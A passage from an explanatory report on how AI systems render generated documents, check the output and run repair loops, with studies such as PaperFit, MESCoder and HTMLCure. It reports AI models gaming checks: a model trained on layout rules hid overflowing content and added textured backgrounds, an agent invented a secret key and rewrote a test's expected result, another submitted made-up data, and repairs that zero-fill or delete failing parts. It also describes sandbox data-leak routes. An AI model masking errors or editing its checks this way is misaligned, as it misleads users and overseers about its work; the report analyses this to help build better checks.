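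A frame that permits scripts may let them contact other servers. A *content security policy* can limit this by restricting the sources from which a page may load scripts, pictures and other material. A strict policy would block an image request sent directly to an attacker's server, but not one that goes through an approved site, as EchoLeak's did. A policy that allows no outside sites is safer than one with a long approved list, but the report must then contain all its fonts and pictures.

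### What a sandbox leaves unchecked

A sandbox does not check whether a document's content is correct. Both the correct sales report and the one that leaves out West can be rendered without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

Some sandboxes change the code they run. Thyme and CodeV adjust a crop that extends past the edge of a picture, so that the program doesn't fail. This helps smaller models, which often make such mistakes. But the resulting picture may show a different area from the one the code specified, without raising an error.

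The finished document can also leak private data. According to Typst's security statement, a malicious document or package could copy files from the project folder into the output as transparent text. The service would then deliver that data with the document, even if the sandbox had no network access. The best protection is to keep unrelated files out of the sandbox, but some services add files automatically. OpenAI's Code Interpreter uploads every file in the model's input, so the sales script could read a confidential contract attached to the same request.

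A sandbox confines only the code that runs inside it. Developers sometimes give Claude a second tool that runs commands on their own machines. Anthropic warns that Claude can confuse the two environments and use the wrong one. Commands that run on the developer's machine have none of the container's limits. Similarly, a web-fetching tool, which some reports need for current data, can contact outside sites even when the container has no internet access.

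Sandboxes sometimes fail because of software flaws or incorrect settings, so careful operators use more than one layer.

Active content leaves the sandbox along with the document. Even a Typst file can produce it when exported to HTML. In *Compiler and HTML security*, a discussion on Typst's forum, a developer building a blogging site pointed out that this export lets authors insert any HTML, including scripts. Typst had no option to prevent this, so the developer planned to filter the finished pages with separate software.

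A sandboxed frame protects readers only while they view the page inside it, so a reader who downloads the page and opens it directly loses that protection. A content security policy still applies to the downloaded page if the service writes it into the HTML, but it does not restrict macros in an office file. A service that delivers editable files therefore needs to inspect each finished file for active content before delivering it.

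## How a system decides that a document has rendered

When the code in the sandbox stops, the system decides whether the result counts as a document. If it does, the user can receive the file. If not, the repair loop starts. The table lists six signals the render check can use, ordered from least to most computation required.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Crashes and errors that the renderer reports | Warnings, and pages that look wrong |
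| Error log | Undefined commands, missing references, lines that are too wide | Faults that the renderer accepts as normal input |
| Output file | Runs that produced nothing | Wrong pages, and old files from an earlier run |
| Browser errors | Scripts that crashed, images and fonts that did not load | Malformed HTML that the browser worked around |
| Scripted page checks | Blank pages, missing images, overlapping elements | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
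| Vision model | Visible faults such as a cropped figure | Small defects, and errors that look normal |

An *exit code* is the number a program returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero means success, and any other number means failure. The sales script with the column "Wset" returns a non-zero code and leaves no PDF, so even the simplest check detects the failure. LaTeX is harder to check because a single run can return a non-zero code and still write a PDF.

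### A LaTeX error that still produces a page

By default, a LaTeX engine pauses at an error and waits for someone to type a response. An automated system has nobody to respond, so it usually runs the engine in *nonstop mode*, which logs the error, works around it and continues. Overleaf's *Using the Stop on First Error compilation mode* explains that the site normally compiles this way and warns that the PDF may contain incorrect output.

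Suppose the model writes the sales report in LaTeX and puts this line under the chart:

```
Data: regional_sales.csv. The total is 410.
```

In LaTeX, an underscore turns the next character into a subscript. It works only in *math mode*, which authors turn on and off with dollar signs. To print an ordinary underscore, the model should have put a backslash before it. In nonstop mode, the engine handles the line like this:

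1. It typesets "Data: regional" as normal text.
2. It reaches the underscore outside math mode and logs an error about a missing dollar sign.
3. It inserts a dollar sign, which turns math mode on, and reads the underscore again.
4. It sets the next letter, "s", as a subscript.
5. It is still in math mode, so it sets the following letters in italics and ignores the spaces between words.
6. It reaches the end of the paragraph, which math mode does not allow. It logs another error and inserts a second dollar sign, which turns math mode off.
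7. It typesets the rest of the report normally and writes the PDF.

The chart on the manager's page is fine, but the text reads "Data: regional", followed by a small lowered "s" and then "ales.csv.Thetotalis410." in italics with no spaces. Overleaf's *Missing $ inserted* shows the same thing happening to the filename math_example.tex.

When LaTeX produces a PDF despite errors, a check that looks only for a PDF passes the document, but a check of the exit code rejects it. Berry (2008) tested faulty input in *exit code and --interaction*, and the engine returned 1 in both its ordinary mode and batch mode, a quieter version of nonstop mode. But the exit code helps only if it reaches the render check. A script that runs LaTeX and then copies the PDF may return the copying step's success code instead of LaTeX's error code. In one experiment, the testing software failed to report runtime errors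 and scored five broken artifacts as valid.

A stricter option is to stop at the first error. Debian's manual page for pdfTeX, a common engine, lists a setting called *-halt-on-error* that does this. But stopping at the first error can reject a nearly perfect document. In one of Overleaf's examples, the author types \texbf instead of \textbf, and the only visible damage is that a word isn't bold. A person in a hurry may prefer to have that PDF. An automated system can usually try again, so it has less reason to accept the error.

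Some LaTeX errors prevent the engine from producing a PDF. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *tmu*, describe a command that lacks its required argument. The engine kept reading for the argument and produced only a log and an auxiliary file, although the earlier text on the page was correct.

### Faults that appear only in the log

A zero exit code does not rule out a visible mistake, because LaTeX treats some mistakes as warnings. LearnLaTeX's *More on* gives an example in which the author enlarges a few words but ends the command with a round bracket instead of a curly one. The engine prints the bracket as ordinary text and keeps the larger size until the end of the document, where it detects the unclosed command and only adds a note to the log.

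If a report refers to a section that has no matching label, LaTeX prints "??" in place of the number and still finishes successfully. Even a correct document shows these marks, and an empty table of contents, after its first run. As Liu and colleagues explain, the engine reads the source from start to finish, so it can't yet know the number of a later section. It saves the numbers in an auxiliary file and reads them on the next run. A render check should therefore wait until the system has run the engine enough times.

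The log also records *overfull boxes*, which are lines or blocks too large for their space. Overleaf's *Understanding underfull and overfull box warnings* classes these as warnings, not errors, and explains that each message gives the excess in points (a point is about a third of a millimetre). A check can use that figure to ignore an excess too small to notice and reject a table that runs off the page.

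Counting errors is less useful because one mistake can cause many errors. If the faulty line in the sales report also contained a real formula, the formula's opening dollar sign would turn math mode off instead of on. The engine would then report errors in a formula that the model had written correctly. LearnLaTeX advises authors to fix the first reported error and not worry about the total.

### Leftover files

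Files left over from an earlier run can make a failed document pass. Suppose the system compiles a sales report and a manager asks for a change. The new source fails before the engine writes any pages, but the old PDF is still in the folder. A check that tests only whether a PDF exists will pass, and the manager will receive the old report as if it were the new one.

Old auxiliary files can hide a broken reference. If an edit removes a section but leaves a reference to it, the next run can still read the section's number from the old auxiliary file. The output then cites a section that no longer exists, and "??" appears only on the run after that.

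Leftover files can also make a good document fail. Overleaf warns that stopping a compilation partway can leave a truncated auxiliary file, which then causes errors that seem unrelated to the source. According to Overleaf's *How to find and fix errors reported in generated files*, if the same errors return after deleting the generated files and recompiling, the source probably contains a mistake. Using a fresh folder for each compilation prevents both problems, but LaTeX then needs extra passes to rebuild its auxiliary files.

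### Browsers, Markdown and office files

Browsers almost always display a page, even when its code is malformed. The HTML standard specifies how to recover from errors such as missing tags, and browsers do this without alerting the reader. For example, if a model opens an HTML comment above a bar chart and doesn't close it, the browser can treat everything below as part of the comment, which it doesn't display. The reader sees a heading and a blank space, and the browser may log no error.

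A *headless* browser, which runs without a visible window, can at least report the problems it detects. DeepSlide, the slide generator from Yang and colleagues, can give its review agent a report of JavaScript errors, failed network requests and basic layout information. The agent also receives the plan for the slide and part of the HTML, with instructions to look for missing pictures and charts. The plan could reveal the missing bar chart even when the browser reports no problems.

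Markdown converters are just as tolerant, since they treat nearly any text as valid input. *LatentMD* (2026) tested what happens when a model marks the boundaries of a code block incorrectly. Markdown opens and closes a code block with a line of backticks, called a fence. If the code contains a similar line, the converter may end the block early and show the rest of the code as ordinary text. Of 1,735 responses with this fault, 93.7% came out visibly corrupted in each of four converters. The same happened to 12.1% of the responses that *LatentMD* had classed as correct, which suggests that its strict test of the source missed some problems.

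A system that checks slides by converting them to PDF in LibreOffice may miss damage, because LibreOffice can open files that PowerPoint reports as damaged. PowerPoint may offer to repair such a file when someone opens it, and the repaired deck may be missing a picture or text box that the program couldn't read. Opening the file in the program that the reader will use is a better test, but it is often impractical on a Linux server.

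### Measuring the page

After the renderer draws the pages, a script can check them. It can reject a page that is all one colour, compare the number of images with the number in the source, and use each element's position to find overlaps.

*AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares rules like these with vision models on slides that six trained annotators had marked for layout faults. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when a check finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms.

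| Fault | Scripted rules | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong slide proportions | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Too much empty space | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Colliding elements | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Unbalanced layout | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The rules took about four seconds per slide, including three to render it, and cost almost nothing. GPT-5.2 took about eight seconds per slide and cost around $200 for 50,000 slides. Newer models may do better. Pan and colleagues designed both the rules and the set of slides, which may have favored the rules. Even so, the rules were weak at finding collisions, although they already ignored harmless overlaps, such as a badge on a corner that didn't hide the main content.

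Models can also learn to satisfy a rule without fixing the page. When Pan and colleagues trained a model with these rules as its reward, it used a web styling command that hides whatever doesn't fit, so a slide could have the right proportions even if it had too much content. The model also added textured backgrounds so that empty areas no longer counted as empty. The researchers then removed the hiding command and background images before measuring the slides.

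*ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) renders the deck after every small edit and tells the model about any overflow, overlap or clipped text, with the exact positions of the elements involved. It leaves out screenshots at this stage because they often made the model hallucinate.

ReDeck allows temporary faults during editing, such as text that overflows until the model shrinks the font. When the model submits the deck, ReDeck rejects it if it has more faults than at the start of the session, so a deck that began with two overlaps can still pass with two.

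A separate critic looks at the rendered slides between rounds of editing. It runs only three to five of its 237 possible checks each time. Tian and colleagues set this limit because they expected that running every check would make the critic's judgments inconsistent and produce minor complaints that lead to conflicting edits. If they are right, a longer checklist can make a render check less reliable when a model has to judge many of the items.

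### Three stages of feedback in SeaSlides

SeaSlides, the slide generator from Fang and colleagues, uses the cheapest evidence first:

1. *Build diagnostics* report compiler errors, browser errors and missing files.
2. *Scripted checks* look for blank pages, signs of overflow and broken requirements, such as the wrong number of slides.
3. *Visual review* has the agent inspect the slides for poor contrast, unclear hierarchy and badly drawn formulas or charts.

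If a stage fails, the model receives the details and repairs the deck before the next stage begins. The system therefore doesn't run a visual review of a deck that the compiler has rejected. A compiler message is also more specific than a picture of a broken slide, since it can give a line number.

Fang and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by removing one at a time and running the system on 40 tasks. GPT-5.5 graded the content, visual style and readability of the source, each from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average of the three. The average includes decks that failed to render, which received low scores.

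| Version | Valid HTML decks | HTML score | Valid Typst decks | Typst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 40 | 4.05 | 40 | 4.06 |
| No build diagnostics | 37 | 3.68 | 21 | 2.54 |
| No scripted checks | 40 | 3.96 | 40 | 3.77 |
| No visual review | 40 | 3.90 | 40 | 3.95 |

Build diagnostics mattered most, especially for Typst, probably in part because the Typst compiler stops at an error, whereas a browser shows whatever it can. Without build diagnostics, the HTML content score still fell from 4.18 to 3.48. The three HTML decks out of 40 that failed could account for at most 0.3 of that drop on a five-point scale, so many of the decks that did render must also have scored worse.

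The smaller effect of visual review doesn't mean it can be dropped, because the earlier stages had already removed many of the faults it would have found. Fang and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large drop for Typst.

### PaperFit and papers that compile but look wrong

PaperFit (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a LaTeX paper that already compiles, and so would pass a basic render check, and tries to fix its layout. To test it, the researchers collected 200 published AI papers, 20 for each of ten journal or conference formats. They then added one to eight faults to each paper's source, drawn from 13 types that included oversized tables, figures far from the text that mentions them, formulas wider than the column and large blank areas.

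The researchers describe the damaged papers as compilable, but in the evaluation only 58% passed the compile test, while 82% rendered. At least 48 papers therefore produced usable page images without compiling cleanly, and a system that checked only for pages would have accepted them.

Yu and colleagues compared PaperFit with the untouched papers and five other repair methods. In the table, "better" is the share of papers that a vision model preferred to the damaged version, and "right length" is the share with exactly the target number of pages.

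| Method | Compiled | Rendered | Better | Right length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58% | 82% | 0% | 38% |
| Fixed rules using the source and log | 52% | 76% | 38% | 44% |
| Model sees source, one attempt | 59% | 59% | 28% | 45% |
| Model sees source and log, several attempts | 61% | 61% | 43% | 62% |
| Model sees source and pages, one attempt | 63% | 63% | 30% | 46% |
| Model sees source, log and pages, several attempts | 98% | 98% | 65% | 55% |
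| PaperFit | 100% | 100% | 90% | 81% |

Seeing the pages helped little when the model had only one attempt. A small change to a figure can move every later page break, and a model with one attempt never sees the result. The model that could see the pages and try several times fixed nearly all the compile failures, but it often stopped at the first version that rendered. In one case, it produced a 20-page version of a paper with a 16-page target.

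PaperFit combines the source, the log, the PDF and the page images into a list of defects. It recompiles and inspects the whole paper after every edit, and accepts the result only if it passes a checklist. It also has rules about which repairs to prefer. The comparison tests all of these together, so it can't show how much the checklist alone contributed.

The evaluation relies heavily on a vision model's judgment. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the model's scores and human ratings across the methods. This correlation supports the ranking of the methods but doesn't show how often the model is right about a particular page.

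Some of PaperFit's failures passed the simpler tests. One paper compiled and had the correct ten pages, but an oversized figure was cropped. Another had the correct 13 pages, but they were all greyed out and unusable. PaperFit met the page target in only about 70% of the hardest cases. Yu and colleagues also warn that vision models can miss small spacing defects.

### What a render check should require

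No single signal is enough, but the cheap ones are easy to combine. A sound render check for a generated document would:

- start in a clean folder, or delete the old output first
- run the renderer as many times as the document needs
- read the exit code of the renderer itself, not of the script around it
- search the log for missing references, missing characters and unclosed commands
- confirm that the output file is new, opens correctly and has a plausible number of pages
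- turn every page into an image and look for blank pages, missing pictures, overlaps and cropped text
- leave the visual review until the other tests have passed
- run where the rendering code cannot change the check or its result.

The system should also record which tests it ran, because one service may report "rendered successfully" as soon as the PDF exists, while another may report it only after inspecting every page.

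Even this check reveals little about whether the content is correct. The sales report that leaves out West passes every test on the list. Its script returns zero, the log is clean, and a vision model would find nothing wrong, because the page doesn't show that there is a fourth region. In TeXFix-Bench, Venkateshmurthy similarly warns that a successful compile does not establish that a document's meaning or appearance is correct.

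## How the repair loop works and how often it succeeds

When a document fails the render check, the system can send the error to a model and ask for a fix. The details vary, but most repair loops follow these steps:

```
result = run(code)
repairs = 0
last_error = none

while result fails the render check:
    error = collect_error(result)
    if repairs == limit or error == last_error:
        stop and report the failure
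    context = select_context(code, error)
    code = propose_edit(context)
    last_error = error
    repairs = repairs + 1
    result = run(code)

deliver the document
```

For the sales report, the error is Python's message about "Wset", and the context is the script and the column names in the manager's table. The report passes after one repair.

The design of the loop can matter more than the choice of model. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran four published repair tools and a simple chat loop with three inexpensive models. The pattern of improvement over successive repairs varied from tool to tool but changed little when the same tool used a different model.

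### What the model sees

Paper2Video, which turns research papers into presentation videos, writes its slides in LaTeX. When a compile fails, it sends the model the full source and the lines of compiler output that begin with "error:". It also clears the conversation after each failure, so the model has no record of its earlier attempts and may repeat a failed edit.

*VisCoder* (Ni, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models fix chart scripts. The model saw the original request, its failed code and the error, and the conversation grew with each round. *AuXSpec* (2026) is a system that writes formal program specifications in the proof-checking language Lean. From the second round on, its repair loop gives the model a summary of the earlier attempts instead of the full history.

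Other loops replace the error message with advice. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) describes one for agents that act by writing programs. Rules sort each failure into one of 14 types, each with a fixed text that gives a diagnosis and short instructions on what the next program must or must never do. The model receives this advice, the task and the documentation, but not the failed program, so it has to write a new one.

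Leaving the failed program out of the retry prompt can help. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small coding models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In some attempts, the model started afresh with no information about the failure. In others, it saw its failed program with either real error feedback or a placebo. Pass rates were at most 2.6 percentage points higher with real feedback than with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. For the two smaller models, pass rates were 6 to 7 points lower with the placebo than with a fresh start. For the largest model, fresh attempts did about as well as the best alternative.

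In 2023, Olausson and colleagues compared repair with fresh attempts on similar computing budgets. The models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* are much weaker than those that now write documents, so its result may not carry over. Starting afresh also has a drawback for documents. A new chart script may be as good as the old one, but a new version of a 20-page report may reword paragraphs that the user has already approved.

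### Changing a line or rewriting the file

Paper2Video has the model return the whole slide source, even to fix one missing brace. If the reply doesn't contain a complete LaTeX document, the code prints a failure message and then crashes when it tries to save the missing source.

*Toward Executable Multi-framework Front-end Code Generation with Self-Correction* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MESCoder, a system that uses smaller edits. It turns a screenshot of a web page into a project for React, Vue or Angular, three frameworks that split a page into many files. For each edit, the model names a file, quotes the old text and supplies the new text. A local repair can change only one file, but the model can also read the files that depend on it. If local repairs aren't working, MESCoder can let the model edit a group of related files together.

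The researchers tested this choice on 87 cases in which local repair had stalled. A loop that made only local repairs got 21.7% of the projects to compile. One that always edited the whole group reached 44.8% but also disturbed files that had been working. MESCoder, which had learned when to switch, reached 76.2%. LaTeX documents can present the same choice. A missing brace needs one small edit, but renaming a command means changing every page that uses it.

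Rewriting a whole page helps most when little of it works. *HTMLCure* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 592,830 attempts to repair AI-generated web pages. Its system opens each page in a browser, tries the controls and scores the page out of 100. The table shows the average change in score.

| Score before repair | Targeted fix | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | +9.1 | +14.2 |
| 40 to 79 | +11.3 | +8.3 |
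| 80 or above | −0.2 | −2.7 |

Rewrites of the best pages lost ten points or more 17% of the time. The sales script produces nothing when it fails, but only one word in it is wrong, so a full rewrite would risk breaking a lot of good code.

### Fixed rules and repair by a model

A *fixed-rule repair* pairs a known error with a known edit. For example, when LaTeX reports a missing dollar sign on a line that contains an underscore, a rule could put a backslash before the underscore. The rule takes almost no compute and always makes the same edit. It would correct the filename regional_sales.csv, but if an author forgot the dollar signs around a formula such as x_1, the formula would compile with a printed underscore instead of a subscript.

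Fixed rules can also make matters worse overall, as they did in the PaperFit comparison, where fewer papers compiled after the repairs than before.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared several approaches on 200 web pages, using GPT-4o to write the code. Their fixed-rule system had templates for the 20 most common compile errors.

| Method | Projects that compiled | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
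| One attempt, no repair | 87.8% | 1.0 | 18 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 89.4% | 4.1 | 53 seconds |
| MESCoder, trained only on prepared examples | 84.1% | 8.4 | 109 seconds |
| MESCoder, full training | 95.4% | 10.2 | 135 seconds |

The fixed rules gained less than two points. The full system gained nearly eight but took more than seven times as long as a single attempt. The partly trained version did worse than no repair, despite making eight times as many model calls.

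MESCoder also plans the page first and builds it in pieces. Without that plan, its success rate fell to 80.8%, so repair doesn't explain all of its gain.

Repair can also combine rules with models. Once Paper2Video's slides compile, its code finds slides with pictures where the compiler reported an overflow. For each one, a rule makes four versions, with the pictures at 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of their original size. A vision model then picks the best version from a grid. The model writes no code at this stage, so it can't change the slide's wording.

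### When the loop stops

| System | Limit | Reasons to stop earlier |
|---|---|---|
| MuninAI | 3 attempts | The code passes, or the same error returns |
| VisCoder's test | 3 rounds after the first run | The script runs and produces a valid chart |
| HTMLCure | 8 rounds, with up to 2 candidates in each | The score reaches 97, or recent rounds bring little or no gain |
| Paper2Video | 10 repairs | The compiler output no longer contains the word "error" |
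| AuXSpec | 18 rounds before it makes a new plan | The component passes |

These limits aren't directly comparable, partly because some systems count the first run and others count only the repairs. Kiecker and colleagues found that developers often choose a limit without testing it.

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. Its repair loop has a useful second rule, which is to stop when the same *error signature* returns, because the model is probably stuck. The system records this signature each time the assistant's code fails. It is a short code computed from the type of error and the last place in the program that the error report lists. For instance, if the model changes the sales chart's colours but leaves "Wset" alone, the next run fails in the same way and the loop stops.

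The rule could also stop a loop that is making progress. If the script misspells two column names, "West" and "South", and the model corrects the first, the second then causes the same type of error, perhaps inside the same library function. The two signatures could match even though the model has fixed one error. Adding the error message to the signature would distinguish them, because the message includes the column name.

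Systems also differ in what they do when they reach the repair limit. After ten failed repairs, Paper2Video continues without reporting a failure. It moves on to the layout stage or, if that stage is turned off, prints that compilation has finished and returns the location where the PDF should be. The user could then receive a damaged PDF or no file at all.

HTMLCure returns the best version from any round, including the original. Wu and colleagues found that the newest version could be worse than an earlier one, especially after the first few rounds. But if every version of the sales script crashes, the system has nothing usable to return, so it should show the manager the error.

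### MuninAI's labels and tests

MuninAI attaches one of three labels to the code it delivers, so that users know how the system checked it:

- *Executed* means that the system ran the code in a sandbox. It does this for Python.
- *Compiled* means that a compiler accepted the code, including its data types, but the system did not run it. It does this for C++.
- *Linted* means that the system parsed the code and scanned it for common mistakes without running it. It does this for R, a language for statistics.

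The programming language determines the check. Fischer and colleagues didn't let the model choose it because the model would have an incentive to pick whichever check required the least work.

The label matters a great deal for charts because a script that plots the wrong column can still pass linting. Running the script at least produces a chart the user can inspect, so MuninAI delivers the chart with the script and its data. The user still has to judge whether the chart is right.

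MuninAI's repair loop takes its tests from the specification or from a separate generation step. It never uses tests that the model wrote for its own code, because a model that controls both can pass by weakening the tests. On the sales report, for example, the model could replace a test for four bars with a test for at least one. Tests for that report could instead come from the manager's request and table.

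### How much each round gains

Ni and colleagues tested chart repair on 175 tasks with three Python charting libraries (Matplotlib, Seaborn and Plotly). If a script failed, the model had up to three rounds to fix it. GPT-4o then scored how well each chart followed the instructions. In the table, a good chart is one that scored at least 75 out of 100.

| Model and library | Ran before repair | Ran after repair | Good before repair | Good after repair |
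|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Matplotlib | 94.9% | 99.4% | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, Seaborn | 83.4% | 92.6% | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-4o, Plotly | 77.7% | 97.7% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Plotly | 69.1% | 97.7% | 51% | 67% |
| VisCoder-3B, Plotly | 60.6% | 64.6% | 44% | 47% |

Repair helped in every case, but it produced working scripts more often than good charts. With GPT-4o-mini and Plotly, the share of scripts that ran rose by nearly 29 percentage points, while the share of good charts rose by 16. After repair, almost every script ran, but a third of the charts still weren't good.

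VisCoder-3B gained only four points, even though its training included 45,000 conversations about correcting code. The models in this test are old, and GPT-4o graded its own charts along with the others, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

Kiecker and colleagues measured the effect of each repair separately, for up to ten repairs, on tasks such as writing code, writing tests and translating programs between languages. The table shows how much each repair raised the number of completed tasks over the previous step.

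| Tool | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chat loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

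The first three or four repairs brought most of the gains, which fell close to zero soon after the fifth to seventh repair. The researchers ran many of the configurations only once, but the same pattern appeared across the tools and models.

The last two rows also show that a large gain from repair can come from a poor first prompt. Both versions of OpenCodeInterpreter had to pass the same tests, but one received the tests before it wrote any code, while the other got information about them only when its code failed. Most of the 871% gain therefore came from information the model could have had from the start. Similarly, a service that includes the exact column names in its first prompt may avoid the "Wset" error and a round of repair.

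Other studies put the useful limit slightly lower. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The first repair helped most, adding between 2.4 and 9.8 percentage points, and the first two rounds gave most of the benefit. For three of the models, a fourth repair added nothing. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* also recommends stopping after about two rounds, though its models had made only about half of their possible gains by then, and improvement didn't approach zero until the seventh round.

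Later repair rounds add fewer successes partly because fewer failures remain. In AuXSpec, 64.3% of the implementations passed without repair, 85.0% passed within one round and 94.4% within two. The first round therefore fixed 58% of the initial failures, and the second fixed 63% of those left.

Most of AuXSpec's repairs addressed mistakes in using Lean and its libraries, such as incorrect calls to library functions. Compiler messages are well suited to faults of this kind. Only 3.1% of the repair rounds addressed failed test cases.

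For document generation, three or four repairs is a sensible starting limit, with an earlier stop if an error repeats. A very poor page may need more, since weak pages in HTMLCure often took several rounds to repair. Many strong pages in HTMLCure were already at their best before any repair. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary programs and web pages, though TeXFix-Bench also measures how often repaired document sources compile.

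### Compiling is easier than being correct

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *ComBench*, tested repairs more strictly. They collected 200 real compile errors from four large C and C++ projects, together with the developers' own fixes. They then applied three measures:

- *Compile success* means that the repair removes the error without introducing another.
- *Semantic correctness* means that the repaired program does what the developers intended. People judged this by hand.
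- *Exact match* means that the developers' fix contains the model's changes, ignoring spaces and comments.

The researchers compared two methods. In the first, the model received the failing file, the error and the files the developers had changed, and it had one attempt at a repair. In the second, an agent received only the error log, but it could search the project, run commands and revise its work for up to 100 steps. The table gives the number of successful repairs out of 200.

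| Model and method | Compiled | Correct | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one attempt | 146 | 82 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt | 114 | 68 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, agent | 131 | 84 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 80 | 42 | 22 |
| Qwen3-32B, agent | 74 | 38 | 20 |

Of the 146 GPT-5 repairs that compiled, 64 were wrong. GPT-5 would rank well above the Claude agent on compile success alone, although the agent produced slightly more correct repairs.

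Claude Sonnet 4 did better as an agent, even though it had to find the relevant files itself. The smaller Qwen model did slightly worse as an agent, and the researchers suggest that weaker models are hurt more by poor searches and failed experiments. These models date from 2025, so current ones probably repair more of the errors. Exact match understates any model's success, because a correct repair can differ from the developers' version.

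GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all failed to fix 34 of the errors in a single attempt. Many of these needed matching changes in several files.

One of GPT-5's wrong repairs was in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet connections. The code used an undefined error name, and a nearby comment gave a weak key as the likely cause of the error. GPT-5 substituted the name of a general internal error, which was already defined. The program compiled, but it would send a misleading alert to the other end of the connection. The developers had changed the code to report a bad key. The same kind of repair in a financial report could replace an undefined command for the euro sign with a working command for the pound sign, and the report would compile with the wrong currency.

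## Repairs that hide an error

A simple render check can't detect error masking, because the repair removes the error message, which is the check's only evidence of the fault.

Some forms of masking involve an *exception*, which is an error that stops a Python program unless the code catches it.

| Form of masking | What the model does | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the failing chart, table or citation, or turns its code into a comment | A report with a part missing |
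| Ignored exception | Catches the error and continues without dealing with it | A chart that lacks whatever the failing line was adding |
| Default or invented data | Supplies zero, an average or a made-up value | A complete chart with a false number |
| Placeholder | Draws an empty box or a generic picture where the figure belongs | A tidy page without the evidence |
| Weakened check | Edits or loosens the test that reported the fault | Whatever the faulty code produces |

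Most of these edits also have legitimate uses. Removing a package that the document never uses is a correct repair, and a script may catch an exception to try a second data source. An edit masks an error when the document loses something it should contain and nothing on the page shows the loss.

An agent can combine several forms of repair that hide an error. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, studied agents that install the software a project needs. One project had a test that required a secret key the agent could not obtain. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, then invented one and changed the test's expected result to match. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a model that could not fix the errors in its Python code, so it wrote hypothetical data and submitted that as its final answer.

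### A sales report with a zero in it

Suppose the sales script reads each region on its own line:

```
north = table["North"][0]
south = table["South"][0]
east  = table["East"][0]
west  = table["Wset"][0]
```

A model could make the error on the last line disappear by replacing that line with these four:

```
try:
    west = table["Wset"][0]
except KeyError:
    west = 0
```

Python raises a *KeyError* when it can't find the column. The script now looks for "Wset", fails to find it, sets West to zero and continues. It draws bars for three regions, leaves an empty space above the label "West" and prints a total of 325. The right repair changes "Wset" to "West" in the original line, which gives a fourth bar of 85 and a total of 410.

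| Evidence | Original script | Zero-fill repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | A KeyError naming "Wset", and a non-zero exit code | No error, and an exit code of zero | No error, and an exit code of zero |
| What a reader sees | No report | Three bars, a gap above "West" and a total of 325 | Four bars and a total of 410 |
| Content check against the uploaded table | Nothing to compare | West is 0 instead of 85, and the total is 85 too low | Every value matches |

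The two repairs look the same in the log. A reader is more likely to tell them apart, but could still miss the error because zero is a believable sales figure. The manager may remember that West sold 85, while a director who receives only the PDF will probably conclude that West sold nothing.

The content check works only because it compares the report with the uploaded table. The zero-fill report names all four regions, and its total equals the sum of its bars, so a check that counts labels or repeats the addition would pass it. *VisAudit* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the same kind of comparison. It introduces one flaw into a chart's script so that the chart contradicts a correct table, and the agent must find and repair it.

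The masked error also stays in the script. If the manager runs it on next quarter's table, West will be zero again, whatever the region sold. If the model put the whole script inside the *try* block and ignored every exception, it would also hide later faults unrelated to West. *LACUNA* (2026), a system in which a program requests missing pieces of its code from a model, has a similar weakness. A *try* block around one request also catches failures in any requests nested inside it, even unrelated ones.

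### Why repair loops drift towards masking

Both the zero-fill repair and the correct repair pass the render check, so the user gets whichever one the model tries first. Instructing the model to make better repairs doesn't change what the loop accepts. The repair module in *CoLLM* (2026), a toolbox for particle physics, prompts the model for "the root cause (not just the symptom)", but its loop ends once the code runs, whether or not the model found the cause.

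Masking an error can also require less knowledge than repairing it. The right repair to the sales script changes only one word, but the model has to know the column's real name, whereas it can set West to zero without looking at the table. The difference grows with the size of the fault. If a map fails because 40 lines of code mishandle its coordinates, the model has to understand those lines to repair it, but it can delete the map in one edit.

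Extra rounds give the model more chances to repair the fault or mask it. The loop continues after a genuine attempt fails, but it stops once the output passes, even if the error is only masked.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) suggests that training adds to the problem. People who rate a model's code may penalise a crash more than a wrong result, so training on their ratings could favour code that keeps running after something has gone wrong. Parris presents this as a hypothesis and has not yet compared models with and without such training. Older repair tools had no such training and still tended to delete things, so the loop's stopping rule can cause the problem by itself.

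### Repair tools that deleted the problem

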